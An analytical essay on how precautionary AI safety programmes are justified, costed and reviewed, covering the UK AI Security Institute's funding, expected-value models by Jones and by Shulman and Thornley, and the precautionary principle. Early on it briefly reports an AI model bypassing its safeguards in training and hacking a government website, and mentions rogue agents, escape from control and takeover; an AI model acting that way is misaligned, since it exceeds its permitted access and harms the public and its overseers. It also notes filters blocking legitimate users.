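# Precautionary AI safety programmes: how they are justified, paid for and reviewed

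## What makes a safety programme precautionary

A precautionary AI safety programme is spending or restraint that a government or company adopts against a harm from artificial intelligence before anyone has proved that the harm will occur or how bad it would be. In October 2026 Britain's Chancellor, John Healey, put an additional £120 million into one such programme, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The AISI is a government body that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing new systems, research and technical standards as uses for the money. Without proof of the harm, it is hard to judge whether £120 million is too much or too little.

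In a Budget passage that appears in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), ministers justified spending more by arguing that the risks increase as AI becomes more capable and more widely deployed. This supports increasing the sum over time but does not establish how large it should be.

### Precaution and prevention

In law and policy, "precaution" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, distinguishes precaution against a likely hazard from prevention of a known harm, using smoking as his example. Acting against cigarettes in the 1950s and 1960s, while scientists were still arguing about the link to lung cancer, would have been precaution. Governments did not act then, and by the 1990s the harm was beyond dispute, so any action was prevention.

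Precaution also requires some evidence of risk, though not proof. The European Environment Agency's working definition calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence", which can differ from case to case, and for a weighing of the pros and cons of both action and inaction, including who bears them. In its 2000 policy, the European Commission called for "reasonable grounds for concern". The European Court of Justice ruled in 1998, in a case about mad cow disease, that EU institutions may protect health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become fully apparent.

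AI programmes tend to involve both prevention and precaution. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Guarding against a repeat is prevention. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*, published shortly before the Budget, noted that some experts warn uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Work to avoid that outcome is precaution. A single AISI test may serve both purposes, so nobody can split the £120 million neatly between them.

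A second distinction, between impact, correction and prevention costs, comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual that British officials use to appraise spending. Impact costs are the losses when a risk comes true, such as lost service during a computer outage. Correction costs are what is spent on putting things right, and prevention costs are what is spent on making the outage less likely or less damaging. (The Treasury's "prevention" includes what Gee would call precaution.) The same Budget funded a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That spending is mostly correction, while AISI's is mostly prevention. Prevention is harder to judge, because a unit that responds to incidents can at least count them.

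### Four kinds of programme, and what they cost

Public testing bodies are the most visible kind. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes AISI as a part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways of reducing the risks. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main cost is public money, and governments differ widely in how much they will spend. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that favours the British model, gives figures of about £66 million a year for AISI and $10 million for CAISI.

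Safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems safer, while a testing body judges a particular model. The two roles overlap, since AISI both does its own research and funds other people's. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme that offers grants of up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as preventing AI misuse and failures in critical systems.

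This kind of research has to pay for computing power as well as salaries, and the computing can cost more. Alongside the AISI money, HM Treasury announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab gets £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of AI models. The credits cost the companies whatever the same computing power would have earned them elsewhere, which is probably less than the face value and could be a good deal less.

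Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer builds around a system to prevent it from, for example, helping a user make a weapon. Each check uses some computing power. Filters can also block people with legitimate requests, such as a biologist with a good reason for asking, and budgets don't record this lost service.

An episode from the week before the Budget, involving websites rather than model safeguards, gives some idea of how lost service can add up. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites down before hackers could exploit the flaws. By LBC's count, 32 British government services went offline for a time. The flaws were real, but people lost access to sites without anyone knowing whether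 a particular site would have been attacked that day.

The remaining kind is delayed or restricted release, in which a developer holds back a finished model or offers it only to customers it has vetted. This requires almost no spending, but the developer forgoes revenue and everyone else waits for whatever good the model would have done. A testing programme can cause the same delay. AISI tests the most powerful models before release, and if a developer waits for the results, that wait is part of the burden of testing.

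A government's safety budget can be a poor guide to how much a country gives up for AI precaution. The money is easy to find in the accounts, but companies and their users bear most of the burden of computing power used, requests blocked and months spent waiting, and most of that burden is never given a monetary value.

### Putting a number on it

When officials know the odds, the expected value of a precaution is simple to calculate. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the average outcome if the same gamble were repeated many times.

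Where lives are at stake, comparing costs and benefits requires putting a monetary value on safety. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which adds up what many people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, in an update for 2025. The name is misleading because the figure is not the price of a particular person's life, and HM Treasury says of the British equivalent that it "is not the value of a life".

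Suppose a hazard has a 2% chance of striking a country of ten million people and would kill 1,000 of them if it did. A programme that costs $100 million would halve that chance to 1%. Expected deaths would fall from 20 to 10, and at $14.2 million per life, the ten lives saved would be worth $142 million. The programme would also cut each resident's risk of dying by one in a million. If each resident would pay $14.20 for that reduction, together they would pay the same $142 million, which is more than the programme costs.

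If the chance is 0.2% instead of 2% and the programme still halves the danger, it saves one life in expectation. It is then worth $14.2 million but costs seven times that.

The result therefore depends on whether the chance is nearer 2% or 0.2%, since the break-even point is about 1.4%. Officials can estimate the chance of a road accident from decades of records, but they have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts call this problem deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes.

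AI can raise all of these difficulties at once. Specialists disagree about how a capable model might cause a disaster and how likely that is. People who agreed on both could still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe. The example above avoided these difficulties by assuming a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths and a programme that halves that chance.

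HM Treasury accepts much of this in its own rules. It warns that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and that the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes such as pandemics. Because nobody can easily put a price on peace, British officials typically don't compare costs with benefits for defence, and instead look for the cheapest way to reach a given goal. That approach is reasonable and might suit AISI too, but it doesn't answer the opening question. An official could use it to find the cheapest way to test ten models without learning whether the country should test ten or a hundred.

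### When nothing happens

Someone takes a precaution or does not, and the hazard is real or is not. That makes four possible outcomes.

| Precaution | Hazard | Result | What people see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | Real | Success: the programme averts or reduces the harm | Little or no harm |
| Taken | Not real | False positive, or false alarm: the money bought no protection | No harm |
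| Not taken | Real | False negative: the harm arrives in full | Harm |
| Not taken | Not real | Nothing spent and nothing lost | No harm |

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They counted a case as a false positive if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected danger was absent. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. They concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

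Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the count as an attempt to measure the problem but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria and had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Four in 88 is also hard to read as a failure rate, because the 88 cases were a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautions. The fraction shows how often those complaints were conclusively supported, but very little about how often precaution wastes money.

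Hansen and Tickner's count of false positives also leaves out decisions to study a risk further, because these are not regulation. It would therefore miss an unnecessary AI testing institute or a pointless AI research grant, however much either had cost.

The last column of the table is hard to interpret because when a government takes a precaution and no harm follows, outsiders can't tell whether the precaution worked or was wasted. This leads to the preparedness paradox, the tendency of successful prevention to make the danger look as if it had never been real. People still argue about whether this happened with the millennium computer bug, which organisations paid heavily to fix before 2000 and which then did little damage. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a precaution that did nothing, since an agency that wants its budget renewed can claim credit for any quiet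 year.

In practice the problem is worse than the table suggests, because a real hazard may never strike. If the country with the 2% danger and the $100 million programme faced its situation 100 times, 98 of them would pass without a disaster even if there were no programme. In one, the programme would prevent the disaster, and in one the disaster would happen despite it. A critic who looks back on any of the 99 cases without a disaster and says the money achieved nothing will be right in 98 of them, even though the programme was worth buying.

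The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence about the size of the danger. With the programme in place, a 2% hazard causes no disaster 99% of the time, and a 0.2% hazard causes none 99.9% of the time. Someone who was unsure beforehand which hazard the country faced will be almost as unsure afterwards.

Arguments about precaution often confuse whether a decision was sound, given what people knew when they made it, with whether it turned out well. In the one scenario where disaster strikes despite the programme, the government decided well and had bad luck. If the danger had been 0.2%, a government that paid $100 million and happened to stop a disaster would look far-sighted, even though it had overpaid sevenfold given what it knew.

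The distinction matters just as much for precautions that nobody took. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, from 2001, collected 14 harmful failures to act. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, some involved scientific uncertainty or developments that took everyone by surprise, while in others people ignored clear evidence of a hazard. The harm may be equally bad in both kinds of case, but only ignoring clear evidence is plainly a bad decision.

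To judge whether a decision was sound, reviewers need a record of how likely the decision-makers thought the harm was, how much they expected the programme to reduce it, and what else they believed they could do with the money. This is one reason HM Treasury tells evaluators to go back to the original appraisal. It also tells them to review how well officials had identified and managed the risks. The public announcement of AISI's extra £120 million describes what the institute will do but includes no estimate of how likely the harms are or how much the money should reduce them. Without one, a reviewer in 2030 who finds that nothing terrible has happened will have little to test the decision against.

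## Calculating how much prevention is worth

An expected-value calculation for an AI catastrophe needs numbers that nobody has observed. A few researchers have estimated them from surveys, standard values used by governments and their own judgement, and they conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention than they do.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend each year to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

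### The formula

Jones imagines a typical person who has a fixed income for a period of some years and divides it between consumption, c, and prevention, x. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ, that AI wipes out humanity. The more people spend on prevention, the smaller δ becomes. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

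u(c) + (1 − δ) × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that comes from consuming c. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. Spending it on prevention gives up u′, the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, and gains a small fall in δ, multiplied by V:

u′ = (fall in δ per extra dollar) × V

The rest is rearrangement. Multiply both sides by x, divide both by u′ × c, and then multiply and divide the right-hand side by δ. The result is the ratio of prevention to consumption, split into three parts:

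x / c = (fall in δ per extra dollar × x / δ) × δ × (V / (u′ × c))

The first part is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones puts a cautious number on each. He takes 0.01 for responsiveness, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1%, say from 1% to 0.9999%. For the risk he takes 1% over the next two decades. American officials value a statistical life at about $10 million and the average American consumed $56,000 in 2023, which makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives his lower bound:

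0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these figures, it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on prevention. The large number at the end contributes most to this result and is also the least controversial, since governments already use it for roads and clean air. A lower value for one of the other two numbers can be offset by a higher value for the other. A risk of 0.1% and a responsiveness of 0.1 also give 1.8%, so someone who thinks the danger is ten times smaller can support the same budget if they think spending is ten times more effective at reducing it.

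Responsiveness is the weak point in this calculation. It varies with how much a country already spends, and it is zero at zero spending, because a 1% increase from zero is still zero. Finding the best budget therefore requires specifying how risk falls across the whole range of spending, from none to a great deal.

### From the formula to 15.8% of GDP

Jones assumes that the risk is 1% with no spending and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, and that people value life at $10 million, discount the future by 1% a year and care less about each extra dollar as they get richer.

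Under these baseline assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or nearly $5 trillion a year for the United States. That spending would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
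| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% to begin with | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% to begin with | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56% |

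Halving the risk and halving the value of life both give 8.3%, because the answer depends only on their product. If spending is ineffective, less of it is worthwhile, and if it is very effective, a smaller sum is enough. The baseline assumes effectiveness between these two cases and gives a higher level of spending than either.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the numbers at random from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and in between in fewer than 2%.

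The share of runs that give zero depends on the ranges Jones chose, so the third that do so here don't amount to a one-in-three chance that prevention is pointless. When he lets the risk go as high as 10%, the share of zeros drops to 12.8% and the average budget rises to 20.7%. A government that doesn't know which run describes the real world has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, and 8.1%, the average of 10 million separately chosen budgets, needn't be the best one.

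### When the answer is zero

It is worth starting to spend only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones reduces this to a short test. Spend nothing if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of income, and is 0.6 at baseline. This figure is based on a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, whose life is worth $10 million today. The danger arrives in 10 years, when they will have 30 years left, so the model reduces the value to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Multiplying by the 1% risk gives 1.2, which is halved to 0.6 because only half the risk is removable. The test multiplies effectiveness (0.5), the years until the danger arrives (10) and willingness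 to pay (0.6). The result is 3, well above 1, so spending is worthwhile.

Now let the risk be 0.1%. Willingness to pay falls tenfold, to 0.06, and the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3. The first dollar would buy 30 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars would buy less, so the best budget is nothing at all. The break-even risk is about a third of 1%. (The formula uses a rounded version of the curve. Without the rounding the break-even point is nearer 0.24%.)

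The recommendation of exactly zero comes partly from the shape of the curve, which includes no cheap first steps. In practice, a country can usually find a few inexpensive measures that do more per dollar than the average, such as fixing a known flaw or testing an AI model for one dangerous ability. Some of these could be worth buying even at a risk of 0.1%. The calculation covers very large programmes and is little help in deciding whether to spend the first few million dollars.

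### Ten years of spending against one year of income

A simple comparison of total costs and benefits casts doubt on the baseline result. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person even at an income of $56,000 a year. In return, each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, less than half the cost.

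The same mismatch follows directly from the assumptions. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of income, so removing half of it is worth 0.3 years. Removing that half takes a full year's income, so people would pay more than three times what the reduction is worth to them.

The model in the March 2025 paper measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which looks like a mistake. If both use ten-year units, a life is worth about 12 units instead of 120. Risk and the value of life affect the answer only through their product, so the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Recommended spending is then zero at a risk of 1%, 8.3% of GDP at 5%, and 15.8% at 10%. It would probably also fall to zero in most of the 10 million simulated cases. The lower bound of 1.8% would hold for a single year of spending,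 or come to 0.18% a year for ten years.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A reader who trusts that survey can still justify the enormous budgets, but not with the 1% figure that was meant to be conservative.

His more modest claim is easier to support. In slides from August 2025, Jones wrote that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over a decade that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. Justifying this takes much less evidence than justifying the baseline, although someone still has to show that the money would reduce the risk by that much.

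### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures the US government could fund. Those for biological threats include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Those for nuclear war include treaties and changes to how missiles are kept on alert, and those for AI include research on safety and governance. They project that all of this would cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

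They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the suite to cut the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is short:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
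2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year brings the value down to $646 billion.

The suite passes the cost-benefit test because its benefits of $646 billion exceed its cost of $400 billion. It would still break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.062 percentage points. The assumptions in steps 3 and 4 are also conservative, so they make the suite look less worthwhile. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and an effect of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

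The philosophical purpose of the calculation is to justify prevention without appealing to the value of future generations. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use that argument, because many voters reject it and, taken at face value, it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test avoids this problem because it limits spending to roughly what people are themselves willing to pay. About 80% of the years of life that the suite would save among Americans belong to people alive now, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

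That part of the argument succeeds, because a finance ministry can justify paying to protect its own citizens without answering the hard question of whether extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves. Shulman and Thornley also consider people who care about the distant future. They argue that if Americans would each give $5 a year for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government should spend the resulting $1.65 billion a year on the refuges.

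The calculation is a much weaker case for AI spending in particular. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which the researchers round up generously. About $300 billion of the itemised total is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion, or about 3%, is for AI safety and governance, although AI is the largest of the three dangers in the estimates they use.

The world has seen about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 per century, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. Using an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering this chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. Nobody can make the same argument for preventing an AI takeover, because there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood or cost.

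The result also depends on a country's population and wealth. A nation with a fifth of America's population would get about a fifth of the benefit, or $129 billion, but the suite would still cost $400 billion. A poorer nation would also place a lower value on each life. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

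### Where the risk figures come from

The probabilities in both calculations are opinions. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over a century by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe. They call the AI estimates their most speculative and admit that researchers' answers in one earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

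Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this point against Jones in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He listed ways expert surveys can mislead, including overconfidence and the framing of questions. He also quoted a former president of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the survey's questions take the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

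A different objection, made in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that work such as Jones's assumes a powerful AI with the wrong goals would harm people if it escaped control, without analysing its incentives to harm or help them. If such an AI sometimes benefited from helping people, the chance of harm would be lower than the chance of losing control. The objection does not apply to the other danger Jones describes, in which a person uses an obedient AI to design a lethal virus.

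Jones uses simulations to address the uncertainty. Interviewed by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that he could not give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". He added that nobody has to believe the probability is 90% before acting, since even 1% would justify large measures. Shulman and Thornley similarly write that their estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value.

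The second reply is better, because their calculation depends little on the level of risk and mainly on the 0.1-point cut. On their figures, the chance of a global catastrophe this decade is about 1.85%, so the suite has to remove only about a twentieth of it. If the true chance were 0.5%, the suite would have to remove a fifth. If it were 0.1%, the suite would have to remove all of it, which no one would expect. The conclusion therefore holds despite a fairly large error in the estimated risk, but not an unlimited one. By contrast, once the units match, Jones's result falls from 8.3% of GDP to zero if the risk is 1% instead of 5%.

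### The missing measurement

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the suite would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend this figure, they imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in everything we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the suite would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. That may well be true, but the thought experiment only restates the estimate in a form that is easier to picture, so it gives a reader who doubted the number no new reason to accept it.

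Jones has no measurement either. He assumes, as a round number, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but no country has ever spent anything close to that on safety research. Nobody had measured how much hazard safety research removes by late 2026, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He explains that this matters because extra time is valuable only if research turns it into protection. A short delay adds a lot of safety if research is productive, but reaching the same level can take years if it is not. Without a measurement, he takes his model's central value for research productivity from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

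Some economists leave out how effective the spending would be. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculate that even at a 1% risk society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate the risk. This seems to support Jones's original numbers, which came from a separate model, but no programme offers that certainty. Willingness to pay sets a ceiling on a sensible budget, and even a budget well below it is wasted if the research doesn't work.

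It is also unclear what should count as safety spending. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to separate investing in safety from building AI differently or more slowly. He put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be about 16 times as large, and it is hard to imagine what the money would buy.

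In a published comment, Judith Chevalier (2025, *Existential AI risk*) agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but questions the value placed on a life. She notes that Jones treats the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses, and that what people pay for safer cars may not show what they would pay to prevent extinction. For a closer comparison, she uses asteroids. She roughly estimates that US spending of about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's work.

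On that evidence, the country behaves as if a life lost in an extinction were worth a tenth of the official value. Chevalier suggests that people may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they may find small probabilities hard to judge and so put too little pressure on politicians. The second explanation seems more likely, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey she cites wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA.

 

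She also worries about free-riding. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else too, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Outside the United States and Europe, hardly any country spends money on the threat from asteroids.

Even a sound case for spending a large total on prevention would not show that any given project works. CAISI's budget of about $10 million a year would pay for itself by saving one American life in expectation. In a country of 340 million people, that means lowering the chance of extinction by one in 340 million. Supporters of almost any project with a sensible purpose can claim that much, and no one could prove them wrong, so the test gives an official little help in choosing between projects.

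### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several dangers that might justify a large budget. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that testing each danger separately and paying for every programme that passes can be a mistake. For each danger, Martin and Pindyck compare the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to be rid of it with the share that removing it would cost.

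In one example, people would give up 60% of consumption to remove the first of two dangers, and removing it would cost 20%. They would give up 20% to remove the second, at a cost of 10%. Each programme passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but if people are fairly averse to risk, the best policy is to remove only the first danger.

This is because the 20% is what people would pay to remove the second danger while the first remains. Someone who may soon be much poorer has more reason to fear a further loss. Once the first danger is gone, removing the second is worth only about 4% of consumption but still costs 10%.

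Martin and Pindyck sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply". Measured in wellbeing, the benefits of removing several dangers add together, but the costs compound, because each new tax falls on people whom the earlier taxes have already made poorer. Removing the worst danger first and then working down the list doesn't always lead to the best policy. In another example with three dangers, society should remove the first if it can remove only one, but the best policy overall is to remove the other two and leave the first alone.

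The ordinary rule still works when the programmes are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's suite would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP, so they can reasonably test it in isolation. That would not be reasonable for a programme that took 15.8% of GDP, because if someone used the same method to justify similar budgets for pandemics and nuclear war, a country could not simply pay for them all.

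Few AI programmes promise to remove a danger completely, but the finding also applies to those that only make it less likely. Halving the likelihood of a danger can be worth more than half as much as removing it. With the same aversion to risk as in the first example, people who would give up 60% of consumption to remove a danger would give up about 47% to make it half as likely.

One programme can also directly reduce how much risk another removes. Shulman and Thornley describe an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point. The same would happen if an AI developer's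 filters and its vetting of customers each halved the chance of a different step towards misuse. If two teams each reported the effect their safeguard would have alone, the reported reductions would add up to the whole risk, even though a quarter of it remained.

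## Deciding when nobody trusts the probabilities

Officials who distrust every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe must still decide how much to spend on preventing one. They can look for a rule that works without an estimate. One such rule, the precautionary principle, has appeared in international declarations since 1982, and decision theorists have proposed more exact rules.

### Weak and strong precaution

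The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A government can still refuse a measure because it costs too much.

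In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions like this one a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without proof that their house will burn. Strong versions demand much more. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A European conference on the seas went further, declaring that "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety should stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

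The weak version lets Britain fund AISI before anyone has shown that an AI model could help build a weapon. The strong version would require a developer to show that its next model could not help build one. Nobody knows how to prove that about a general-purpose system, so the strong version would probably be a ban in practice.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle position. Once officials have reasonable grounds for concern, they may act, but they take on several duties when they do:

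- **Proportionality.** The measure has to fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. A total ban may be excessive, although in some cases it is the only possible response.
- **Costs and benefits.** Officials must compare acting with not acting, and include an economic analysis where that is feasible. They should still give public health more weight than economic considerations.
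- **Review.** The measure is provisional but has no fixed end date. It stays for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Meanwhile research must continue, and governments should not use tight budgets to excuse long delays.

The duty of review would be demanding for AI, because a government that required developers to get a licence for frontier models would also have to support research that might show the licence is unnecessary.

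The Commission allows lawmakers to put the burden of proof on producers, as they do for products that need approval before sale, but not as a general rule. It also counts funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures, and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes right. The principle can therefore support anything from a small grant to a ban. The Commission leaves the choice to politicians, who have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

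Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that states must therefore regulate existential risk from AI under the human right to life. Even if courts agreed, a state would still have to decide how strict its regulation should be.

### Two rules that do without probabilities

Some rules in decision theory pick an option without using probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

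Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 1,000, in any unit. A safety programme that costs 10 would cut the loss to 400. A pause in AI development would cut the loss by the same amount but cost 800.

| Option | Cost if there is no catastrophe | Cost if there is one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 590 |
| Programme | 10 | 410 | 10 |
| Pause | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The programme is the better choice under both rules. With it, the country loses at most 410, and its largest possible regret is the 10 it spent if no catastrophe comes. If the country does nothing and the catastrophe strikes, it loses 590 more than it would have with the programme.

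The pause fails both tests. It costs 800 to save 600, so a country that paused would be worse off than one that did nothing whether or not the catastrophe came, and no probability could justify it. Not knowing the odds is therefore not enough to justify a precaution, because decision-makers still need to know roughly what it costs and how much harm it prevents.

The two rules can disagree when the pause costs less. Suppose it costs 500 and the only alternative is to do nothing. The worst outcome is then a loss of 900 with the pause and 1,000 without it, so maximin favours the pause. Minimax regret favours doing nothing, because the country would regret the 500 if it paused and no catastrophe came, while doing nothing risks a regret of at most 100.

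In this simple choice, maximin justifies spending up to 600 on a precaution that saves 600, and minimax regret justifies spending up to 300. An expected-value calculation justifies spending up to 600 multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe, which is 6 if the probability is 1%. Maximin and minimax regret don't use a probability, but they can justify as much spending as a very high one would. Here, the maximin limit is the same as the expected-value limit at a probability of 100%, and the minimax regret limit is the same as at 50%.

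The case for maximin is therefore stronger with conditions attached. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes three from the philosopher John Rawls. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes possible under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change met them.

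Sunstein doubts that people often care so little about what they give up. He writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which is hard to defend if the country can easily absorb a $10 million loss. A society that applied maximin to every catastrophe it could imagine might also spend so much on them that it had nothing left for an ordinary danger with a 90% chance of happening.

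Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that every choice reveals how likely the chooser thinks an event is. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, which doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. I think he is right, but the dispute matters less than it seems because complete ignorance is rare.

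 Regulators can often say at least that a probability lies above one figure and below another.

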